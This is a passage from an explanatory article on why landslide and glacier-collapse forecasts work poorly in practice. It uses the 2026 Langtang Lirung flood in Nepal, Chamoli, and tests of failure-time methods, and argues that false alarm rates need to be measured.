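Some other signs appeared late. A report by HiRISK, a research group that studies high-mountain hazards, found that water had begun to flow faster inside the glacier and that the meltwater had turned brown by 24 August. Streams below glaciers often run brown in summer, though, and nobody has counted how many did so that week without a collapse. Guo and colleagues, whose reconstruction Li summarises, found possible brief seismic activity before the main event. Instruments on the slope might have detected it, but there were none.

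Weather data would not have predicted the date of the collapse either. Li compared rainfall before the collapse with the same periods in the previous 25 years, using two data sets, five time spans and six areas. In none of the 60 comparisons did the rainfall rank in the wettest tenth. The week before the collapse was unusually warm, and at the grid point nearest the slope it was warmer than the same week in any of those years. But Weedman counted 44 days above freezing that summer at 5,800 metres, only one or two more than in each of the two previous summers, when there was no collapse.

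### Chamoli, 2021: years of movement and no date

An earlier Himalayan disaster had shown that seeing movement is not the same as forecasting a collapse. On 7 February 2021, about 27 million cubic metres of rock and ice fell in the Chamoli district of northern India. The avalanche became a debris flow that wrecked hydropower plants and killed more than 200 people.

Weedman writes that that slope had moved tens of metres over months to years, and that the movement was visible in free satellite archives that nobody was checking. This was a far stronger signal than anything reported from Langtang Lirung, but it had lasted so long that officials could not have used it to predict when the slope would fail. To act on the movement alone, they would have had to keep workers away from the plants, about 15 and 26 kilometres downstream, for years. With the same information, they could have put instruments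 on the slope or moved the workers' camps without knowing the date of the collapse.

Researchers are still using Chamoli to test automatic methods. *Deep Learning for Satellite-Based Mountain Hazard Screening* (2026) compares an image from 16 January 2021 with one from 25 February. The collapse happened between those dates, so the comparison can map what changed but could not have warned anyone. Even with only two images, the researchers had to mask out about a third of the scene.

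Cook and colleagues reported in 2021, based on the Chamoli flow, that regional seismic networks could distinguish such a flow from ordinary ground noise and could in principle support automatic public alerts within minutes. In 2026, the Trishuli valley had no such system.

### Screening 5,000 slopes

After the August collapse, several scientists proposed having computers search radar images of the entire Himalaya for moving slopes. Jakob Steiner, a geologist at the University of Graz who worked on the HiRISK report, said there were "thousands and thousands of glaciers" and the solution had to work at that scale. Weedman thinks a search would have found the Langtang Lirung site, because it was a moving patch of ice above a steep gully, a river and villages. But a search would also flag the many other places that fit that description.

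Suppose a system screens 5,000 slopes, one of which will fail in the coming year. It catches 90% of the slopes that will fail and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Correct flags: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- Wrong flags: 0.01 × 4,999 = about 50
- Chance that a flagged slope fails: 0.9 / 50.9 = about 1.8%

A system that sounds nearly perfect is therefore wrong about more than 98% of the slopes it flags, because slopes that don't fail outnumber those that do by 5,000 to one. Even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The next table shows which improvement would help.

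| Share of failing slopes caught | Share of others wrongly flagged | Slopes flagged | Chance that a flagged slope fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 51 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 51 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 6 | 15% |
| 90% | 5% | 251 | 0.4% |

Catching every failing slope would barely raise the chance that a flagged slope fails, while cutting false flags tenfold would raise it about eightfold. If two slopes fail in a year instead of one, that chance roughly doubles, to 3.5%. Two failures may be closer to the truth in a bad year. Choubey reports that satellite images confirmed another rock-ice avalanche and a flood in Nepal's Budhi Gandaki basin within seven weeks of the August disaster.

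A 1% rate of wrong flags may be optimistic for the Himalaya. Steep mountains with glaciers and monsoon rain probably have many moving slopes, and most of them will not collapse next year.

*Which Site, and When* (Kahn, Arjel and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks before the collapse, tested how well free data can rank dangerous sites. The team trained models on elevation, steepness, ruggedness, temperature and rainfall. The score is the chance that a model ranks a slope that failed above one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models seemed to reach about 0.9 for landslides. When the team compared each failed slope only with similar slopes nearby, the score dropped to 0.71, because the models had partly learned which mountain ranges are wet.

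If the scores of failing and stable slopes follow two bell curves of equal width, a model at 0.71 falls far short of the invented detector. To catch 90% of failures, it would also flag about 69% of the stable slopes, or some 3,450 out of 5,000. If it may flag only 1% of the stable slopes, it catches about 6% of failures. Measurements of movement should predict failures better than terrain and climate alone, and most of the landslides in this test were triggered by rain and were not rock-ice avalanches. But nobody has yet shown that such measurements can catch close to 90% of failures while flagging only about 1% of stable slopes.

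Whether a 1.8% chance justifies action depends on the action. For a year-long evacuation, the figures used for the invented Swiss village give a break-even probability of 1.6% if half the residents would otherwise die. A 1.8% chance is close to that threshold under the cost-loss rule, but officials who acted on it would empty about 55 valleys for nothing for each one they emptied in time, and few communities would survive that.

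Closer monitoring is much easier to justify. At the 400 francs a day paid at Trift, radars on all 51 flagged slopes would cost about 7.4 million francs a year, compared with 730 million for all 5,000. Monitoring remote Himalayan sites would cost more than monitoring a Swiss cable-car station, but screening first would still save money. If the radars then catch 90% of the failing slopes and wrongly raise the alarm on 10% of the rest, there would be about six alarms a year, each with a 14% chance of being right. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but a slope that speeds up every monsoon could cause a false alarm in both.

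### Minutes near the source, hours on the plains

Once the rock had fallen, the danger was certain, and people had to be warned before the flood reached them. The table uses Rauniyar's reconstruction, in Nepali time. Text messages went out shortly before 09:00. The last column assumes an automatic alarm five minutes after the collapse, the limit Rauniyar proposes.

| Place | Flood arrives | Lead time from the text messages | Lead time from an alarm at 08:42 |
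|---|---|---|---|
| Gyirong Port and Timure, on the border | about 08:44 | none, about 15 minutes late | 2 minutes |
| Syabrubesi, 14 km further on | 08:50 to 08:54 | none, 5 to 10 minutes late | 8 to 12 minutes |
| Betrawati | about 09:00 | almost none | 18 minutes |
| Gaidakot, on the edge of the plains | 15:30 | about 6½ hours | nearly 7 hours |

The table's arrival time for Betrawati is probably too early. The flood covered the 14 kilometres to Syabrubesi at about 23 metres a second, and would have had to speed up considerably after that to reach Betrawati by nine. People in Betrawati may have had more time than the table shows.

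At the border, even a very fast alarm would have helped only those who could reach high ground at once. Safety in places like Timure depends more on where people build. Li estimates that the built-up area in the zone the flood later hit grew twelvefold between 1975 and 2020. Rauniyar recommends zoning, help for people who want to move, and raised platforms close to the houses.

At one school in the valley at or below Syabrubesi, the headteacher heard of the flood only minutes before it arrived and got all 900 children out without a siren, a drill or a marked route. This is a single case, and schools that got no warning have no similar success to report, but it suggests that ten minutes can be enough to evacuate a large group if someone in charge acts immediately.

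### Where the chain broke

The collapse shook the ground as strongly as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake, and seismometers around the world recorded it. Seismic waves cross 100 kilometres of rock in under 20 seconds, so nearby stations had the signal long before the flood reached the border. For a few hours, officials in Kathmandu and Beijing mistook the collapse for an earthquake. Kristen Cook, a geomorphologist in Grenoble, told Scientific American that the data pointed to a large mass falling down a mountain. Experts could identify the collapse from the seismic signal, but no system did so automatically, and no procedure linked the signal to an alarm.

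The river gauges didn't make up for the missing forecast. Nepal's Department of Hydrology and Meteorology learned of the flood by telephone from district officials at 08:56, 19 minutes after the collapse. The messages followed within a few minutes, so most of the delay came before that call.

A gauge can help warn of a flood even if the flood destroys it. If two stations stop transmitting within minutes of each other, the upstream one first, a warning system can treat this as a flood and raise the alarm without a high reading. One gauge may just have lost power, but two failing in that order so quickly are hard to explain any other way. Seismometers can also detect floods from a safe distance. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier glacial flood that seismometers detected about five hours before it reached a village.

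The number of lives a faster alarm would have saved depends on where people died, which is uncertain. Rauniyar writes that the toll was heaviest in Chitwan and Nawalparasi, on the plains, where people had hours to leave. But rivers carry bodies, and these districts may only be where searchers found them. If many people did die there, they either did not receive the text messages or were not persuaded by them, and a faster alarm would not have been enough. Damage counts suggest that many people were between the plains and the upstream villages of Timure and Syabrubesi. Emergency mappers found 695 destroyed buildings in those two villages, while the government counts about 7,500 damaged or destroyed homes overall.

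An automatic alarm would sometimes mistake an earthquake for a collapse, and Nepal has many earthquakes. Each false alarm would cost little, since two hours on a hillside cost 12.50 francs a person at the Swiss rate. If one in ten of those who stayed would die in a collapse, evacuating is justified when the probability of a collapse is about 1 in 56,000. People could still stop trusting the sirens if they sounded after every tremor. Hydropower operators would also lose income each time they closed their intakes, although 14 of their projects were in the flood's path.

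The alarm also has to stay in force after the first wave. USGS recorded a second signal, equivalent to magnitude 4.2, about three hours after the collapse, when rescuers could already have been in the valley. The next day Chinese authorities told Nepal that a new lake of about 2 million cubic metres had formed behind debris and was likely to breach around 1 September. Rauniyar calls this message the first quantified warning across this border before an event. The lake drained without another disaster.

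## How well forecasting methods do when tested on many failures

The satellite analyses of Langtang Lirung relied on hindsight, and so do most tests of forecasting methods. Researchers collect records of slopes that failed, apply a formula and report how close the predicted date was to the actual one. These tests can show that one method is more accurate than another, but not how often a method would be right on a slope that may or may not fail.

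### How back-analysis flatters a method

Knowing when a slope failed affects choices that look purely technical, such as the starting point for the inverse velocity method. Different starting points give different forecast dates. Suppose a slope moves at 10, 11, 16, 17 and 30 mm/day on days 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table gives the date forecast by a line through the first and last inverse speeds in each of four possible windows.

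| Window | Forecast failure time |
|---|---|
| Days 0 to 8 | day 12.0 |
| Days 2 to 8 | day 11.5 |
| Days 4 to 8 | day 12.6 |
| Days 6 to 8 | day 10.6 |

If the slope fell in the middle of day 10, an analyst could argue afterwards that the real acceleration began on day 6 and report a nearly perfect forecast. But on day 8 the team would not have known whether it had two and a half days left or four and a half.

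Leaving out the slopes that sped up and then settled distorts the results even more. Suppose a method gives the right date for 80% of collapses and a confident, wrong date for only one in five of the accelerations that settle. At Veslemannen, 15 crises settled before the one that ended in collapse. Over a similar series of crises, the method would be expected to give three wrong forecasts and 0.8 right ones, so only about 21% of its warnings would be correct, compared with the 80% success rate measured on collapses alone.

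Better curve fitting may not solve this problem. Faillettaz points out that different processes, including rain and other outside influences, can cause similar accelerations, so the records of two slopes can look alike until one slope falls and the other slows down.

### Three methods on 15 past failures

In *Landslide forecasting and factors influencing predictability* (2016), Intrieri and Gigli tested three forecasting methods, including the inverse velocity method, on 15 past failures: ten landslides, four of Fukuzono's laboratory slopes, and a bulge on the Stromboli volcano that ended with a new vent opening.

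Saito's method measures how long a slope takes to move each of several equal distances. If a slope takes eight days to move 10 centimetres and four days to move the next 10, each further 10 centimetres should take half as long as the last, so two days, then one day and so on. These times add up to 16 days, so the method forecasts failure on day 16. The third method, by Mufundirwa and colleagues, multiplies each speed by the time of the reading and plots the product against the speed. The steepness of the line is the forecast failure time. A slope that moves at 10 mm/day on day 0 and 20 mm/day on day 5 gives products of 0 and 100, so the line rises by 100 over a change of 10 in speed, and the forecast is day 10.

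Intrieri and Gigli recalculated the forecast failure date with every new reading and plotted each forecast against the time it would have been made. In a good plot, the forecasts settle around one date, while in a bad one the date moves back with every reading, as it did at Brienz. They scored each plot from 1 to 5. There were 38 records because some slopes had several instruments. The inverse velocity method scored as follows.

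| Score | What the forecasts did | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Settled on or close to the true date | 11 |
| 3 | Swung around the true date with some scatter | 10 |
| 2 | Varied so much that their average was very uncertain | 15 |
| 1 | Never settled | 2 |

Saito's method did about as well, averaging roughly 3, and the third method averaged about 1.7. These results are modest, and the test was easy because all 15 cases ended in failure and the scorers knew when each failure happened.

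How well the methods did at Mount Beni depended heavily on the instrument. The 20 records came from the same slope, but their combined scores for the three methods ranged from 4 to 10 out of 15. Many of the instruments measured cracks at the side of the mass or inside it, which did not always represent the movement of the whole mass. The most predictable failures otherwise had little in common in volume, brittleness or history, so a team would struggle to tell beforehand whether its slope's failure would be predictable.

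### Four methods on 75 failures

A larger comparison used 75 past landslides and the full record of each. It tested the inverse velocity method and three alternatives.

| Method | How it finds the failure time | Accuracy compared with inverse velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum inverse velocity | Ends the line at a realistic final speed instead of at infinite speed | 23% better on average |
| Slope gradient | Mufundirwa's plot of speed times time | 87% worse on average |
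| Velocity over acceleration | Divides speed by acceleration to get the days left | Errors about 7 to 12 times as large |

The last method divides speed by acceleration and needs no graph. For a slope that moves at 20 mm/day and speeds up by 4 mm/day every day, the method forecasts failure in 20 / 4 = 5 days. But it magnifies measurement errors, because instruments record positions, and speed has to be calculated from differences between positions and acceleration from differences between speeds. The success of the minimum inverse velocity method supports Voight's objection that no slope reaches infinite speed. However, the analysts derived the final speeds from slopes that had already failed, and a team monitoring a new slope would have to use a value from other slopes.

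In *A reliability evaluation of four landslide failure forecasting methods*, Sharifi, Macciotta and Hendry (2024) tested the four methods in simulated real time on 75 past failures. They argue that a back-analysis can't show whether a warning system would raise meaningful alarms. Their procedure fits each method using only the data available at the time of the forecast, but it can't give a false alarm rate because all 75 slopes failed.

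Leinauer, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards prospective failure time forecasting of slope failures*, tried to remove the analyst's choices from the calculation. Their program smooths the readings over several periods at once, detects the start of the acceleration automatically and makes a new forecast with every reading. It uses the spread between the forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. They calibrated it on a rock block at Grabengufer, above the Swiss village of Randa, where a sensor kept transmitting until the minute before the block fell. They then tried it on past failures with readings taken at intervals of two minutes to a few hours.

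The forecasts scatter widely when the acceleration starts and converge as the failure approaches. According to Leinauer's article *When is a rock slope going to fail?*, their quality depends mainly on how often the instruments measure and how noisy the readings are, and much less on the type of failure. The team used every record it could find with at least daily readings and a known failure time, so the sample contains only slopes that failed. The program therefore shows when forecasts begin to agree on a slope that is going to fail, but nobody has used it to show how often they also agree on a slope that later slows down.

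### La Saxe: automatic forecasts during a crisis

The La Saxe rockslide, about 8 million cubic metres of rock in the Italian Alps, threatens the E25 highway and two villages in Courmayeur. Snowmelt speeds it up in spring. An automatic total station measures about 30 reflectors every hour, and officials can close the road and evacuate houses when a reflector moves faster than 1 or 2 millimetres an hour, averaged over a day. Once the slope crosses the top threshold, officials have no further guidance on how long to keep people out.

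Manconi and Giordan (2015), in *Landslide early warning based on failure forecast models*, added a forecast that starts when the slope's speed passes the top threshold. A computer fits inverse velocity lines to readings from the last 12 hours, 24 hours, 48 hours, week and so on. It repeats each fit many times, for example 1,000, on randomly resampled readings and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the predicted failure dates. It then calculates a reliability figure from how closely the readings follow the line. They interpret a figure of 80% as an 80% probability of failure within the range, provided the slope keeps accelerating as before.

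The main uncertainty is usually whether the slope will keep accelerating smoothly, as the storms at Veslemannen showed. A straight line through past readings shows that it has done so until now, but the reliability figure can't measure the chance that this will continue.

The system did best on a collapse on 21 April 2013, when a reflector was standing on the part that fell. About 80% of the forecasts from the preceding week gave a range that included the actual time. There were also many false alarms, which Manconi and Giordan define as forecasts that put the failure too early, on average by two and a half to three days. When they kept only forecasts with a reliability above 90%, almost none put the failure too late. People would have been out in time, unless officials had let them return when the forecast date passed.

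The failures in spring 2014 were harder to forecast. The reliability figure rose in all the time windows from 31 March to 15 April. About 5,000 cubic metres fell on 17 April and 30,000 on 21 April. None of the reflectors was on the parts that collapsed, the acceleration was irregular, and the rock moved too fast for the radar to follow. Manconi and Giordan found the scores for these events difficult to interpret and suggested forecasting a "critical time range" instead of a date in such cases.

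The two falls at La Saxe in April 2014 together made up less than half a percent of the unstable mass. For the villages, the more important forecast was whether the rest would fall, and it did not. Manconi and Giordan scored forecasts only for the week before each collapse, although they had continuous measurements since 2009. Including the spring seasons when the slope sped up but little fell would have shown how often the system confidently predicts a date for a collapse that doesn't happen.

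### Swings, outliers and the causes of acceleration

The log-periodic formula, which adds shrinking swings to the smooth acceleration, had its best-known successes on Alpine glaciers. In 2025 Lei and Sornette reported statistical evidence for the same pattern from 52 landslide crises, which makes it less likely that the swings are peculiar to a few glaciers. But the pattern is easier to find in a complete record than to use while measurements are still coming in.

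Lei and Sornette's 2026 test covered Preonzo, Veslemannen and Stampa, a Norwegian slope above the E16 highway. They added the data step by step, as if the failure were still to come. At Preonzo the forecast dates varied widely and became precise only on the last day. At Stampa some early forecasts had a narrow margin of error but kept predicting that the slope was about to fail. They warn that noise or even rounding can change the results greatly, and their scheme never raises the alert level based on the formula alone.

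The factor by which the remaining time shrinks from one swing to the next is called λ. On the glaciers it was always close to 2, so forecasters could set it in advance. The landslide test also allows any λ from about 1.5 to 8, which makes it easier to fit meaningless swings.

The alert levels depend mainly on the distribution of speeds. The alert turns yellow when fast movement becomes more common across the slope, orange when one sensor records speeds too extreme for the distribution that fits the rest, and red when about half the sensors do.

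| Slope | Red level reached | Collapse | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preonzo | 9 May 2012 | 15 May 2012 | 6 days |
| Veslemannen | Mid-August 2019 | 5 September 2019 | About three weeks |
| Stampa | 30 June 2023 | 1 and 3 July 2023 | About a day or less, then two to three days |

At Preonzo the scheme would have done better than the crisis team, which let workers return to the factories on 8 May. The scheme would have turned red the next day and stayed red until the collapse. At Stampa it would have given time to close a road, but perhaps not to evacuate a village. The only real test of whether it gives false alarms comes from Veslemannen's earlier crises, and it never turned red during them.

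Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2023), in *Dragon-king detection for real-time forecast of catastrophic rock slope failures*, used the outlier test alone on several slopes, including Moosfluh in Switzerland and Veslemannen. "Dragon-king" is Sornette's name for an event too large to belong to the same distribution as the others. They report considerably fewer false alarms than with speed thresholds. That is the right comparison, but the strength of the result depends on how many harmless crises they tested.

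Sorting bursts of movement by cause could also reduce false alarms. In their earlier work on Preonzo, Lei and Sornette divided bursts into four types, according to whether rain or internal damage drove them and whether the slope was close to the point where movement sustains itself. A burst driven by rain on a slope far from that point should die out. But identifying the type depends partly on how quickly the burst fades, and by then officials have already decided whether to evacuate.

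The same work also shows that the speed before the Preonzo collapse followed one power law at first and another in the final stage, with α, the exponent in the failure law, at about 1.5 and then about 3.0. A straight inverse velocity line would have given about half the time actually left in the early stage and about twice as much in the final stage. The predicted date would therefore have been too late just when officials are most likely to act on it.

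### Forecasts from the early stage of creep

Two studies from 2026 suggest that forecasters need not wait for a slope to accelerate before predicting when it will fail. One, by Lei and Sornette, gives the rule that the time to failure is about 1.53 times the time to the lowest speed. At Veslemannen they measured time from the last big burst of movement, on 14 August 2019. The speed was lowest nine days later, so the rule predicts a collapse after 1.53 × 9 = 13.8 days, on 28 August. The slope fell on 5 September, 22 days after the burst.

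Eight days is a fair margin for a forecast made so early, but the forecast relied on hindsight, since nobody could have known on 14 August that this burst was the last. The ratio also varies, from 2.4 at Veslemannen and 2.1 for the Etna basalt to about 1.2 for the paper sheets in *Early Prediction of Creep Failure via Bayesian Inference of Evolving Barriers* (Verano-Espitia, Mäkinen and colleagues, 2026). If a slope is slowest on day 10, these ratios put the failure between day 12 and day 24. Every case in the fit ended in rupture, so it gives no false alarm rate.

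Verano-Espitia and colleagues pulled on 39 sheets of paper with a constant force until they tore, and recorded the tiny sounds of the fibres cracking. Their Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible lifetimes and narrows it as the sounds arrive. By about 10% of a sheet's lifetime, its forecasts roughly matched the real failure time. When the method used the stretching of the paper instead, it worked only after about 90% of the lifetime had passed.

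In one stretching experiment, a small jump in the measurements halfway through made the method predict almost immediate failure, but the forecast recovered once the jump had passed. A rainstorm could cause the same kind of false alarm on a slope.

The researchers expect the approach to work for landslides and other natural ruptures, but the obstacles are considerable. They knew when the loading began and used earlier tests on the same material to help set the starting ranges, including an expected count of about 250 cracking sounds. That count depends on the sensor and its settings. A mountain has no known start time and no identical copies to test. All 39 sheets tore, so the test gives no false alarm rate.

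### A detector with perfect precision

Machine learning can process far more measurement points than a person can. Liu, Bailey and Tordesillas (2026, *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality of Ground Motion*) tested a detector on radar records of four collapses at three mines, with 2,622 to 6,624 points per mine. For each point, the detector scores how much the movement stands out from that of other points and from the point's own past movement, then multiplies the two scores. It needs no training on labelled failures.

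The method's precision was 1.000 for all four collapses, so every point it flagged lay inside the area that fell. The lead times were 0.1, 3.0, 7.3 and 5.1 days. A standard clustering method scored between 0.04 and 0.999, and a neural network between 0.33 and 0.98.

Liu and colleagues calculated precision at the moment of collapse, so the figure shows that the detector finds the right part of a wall that is already failing. Mine operators can use this to decide which benches to clear. The lead times also depend on hindsight, because they are measured from when the highest-scoring points move into the area that later fell and stay there. Liu and colleagues left out recall, the share of real failures detected, because they had no reliable count of failures.

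The three records together cover about 66 days, and each contains a collapse. Even no false alarms in that time would be weak evidence about the detector's normal behaviour, because a detector that raised one every 22 days on average would have a 5% chance of raising none in 66 days. The study doesn't report how many false alarms the detector raised. A fair count would also require checking what happened on the wall, since one apparent false alarm, a second surge in the score at the first mine, was later found to be a series of smaller collapses.

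### What a fair test needs

| Test | Slopes or crises that did not fail | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 past failures, three methods | None | None possible |
| 75 past failures, simulated real time | None | None possible |
| Leinauer's automatic program | None | None possible |
| La Saxe, 2013 and 2014 | Only the week before each collapse counted | Only for dates that came too early |
| Preonzo, Veslemannen and Stampa | Earlier crises on slopes that later fell | No false red level, from very few slopes |
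| Failure time from the lowest speed | None | None given; the authors expect false alarms |
| 39 paper sheets | None | None possible |
| Detector at three mines | None | None given |

A better test would use forecasts that nobody can adjust later. Researchers would publish the smoothing, the starting rule and the alert threshold beforehand, and a computer would store every forecast with the time it was made. Leinauer's team has already done part of this for the Hochvogel, a 2,592-metre summit in the Alps where a wide crack separates 200,000 to 600,000 cubic metres of rock from the rest. The team wanted a method ready before any lasting acceleration, because it would be too late to develop one during a crisis. If the loose rock starts to accelerate, the forecasts will be made before anyone knows whether the summit will fall.

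The test also has to count every crisis, so researchers need to define one in advance, for example as any day on which a slope exceeds its lowest threshold. PreventionWeb's *Alert threshold assessment based on equivalent displacements* describes a method tested on both false alarms and real collapses, which shows that such data exist. The number of crises needed is not huge. If a method raises no alarm in 30 crises that end without a collapse, researchers can be about 95% confident that its false alarm rate in such crises is below 10%. But the crises should come from many slopes, since 30 storms on one mountain mostly show how well the method works there. Leinauer says that most monitoring data are not public, which may be a bigger obstacle than the number of crises needed.

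Scoring should reward warnings that come early enough to use. Suppose method A forecasts a collapse to the hour, but only one day ahead. Method B warns five days ahead, but it gets the date wrong by three days and also raises four false alarms. A would score higher in an ordinary back-analysis. But if the invented Swiss village of 300 people needs three days to leave, A's warning would come too late to prevent the full loss of 1.05 billion francs. With B, the village would evacuate five times, at a total cost of about 1.1 million francs if each evacuation lasts five days.

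A useful score also compares each method with a trivial one. Verano-Espitia and colleagues compared theirs with a forecast that the sheet is always about to tear. For most of a sheet's life, the forecasts from stretching were hardly better. On slopes, the equivalent would be always forecasting that nothing will happen this week, which is right almost every time. A method that can't improve on that across a few hundred slope-weeks is not ready to be used for evacuation decisions.

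Warning agencies already have much of the data needed to measure false alarms. NVE, the Norwegian agency that issued the warnings at Veslemannen, partly funded the test of the outlier scheme on three slopes that collapsed. It also has years of readings from the rest of Mannen, which has not collapsed. Running the scheme on those readings would show how often it gives a false red alert.
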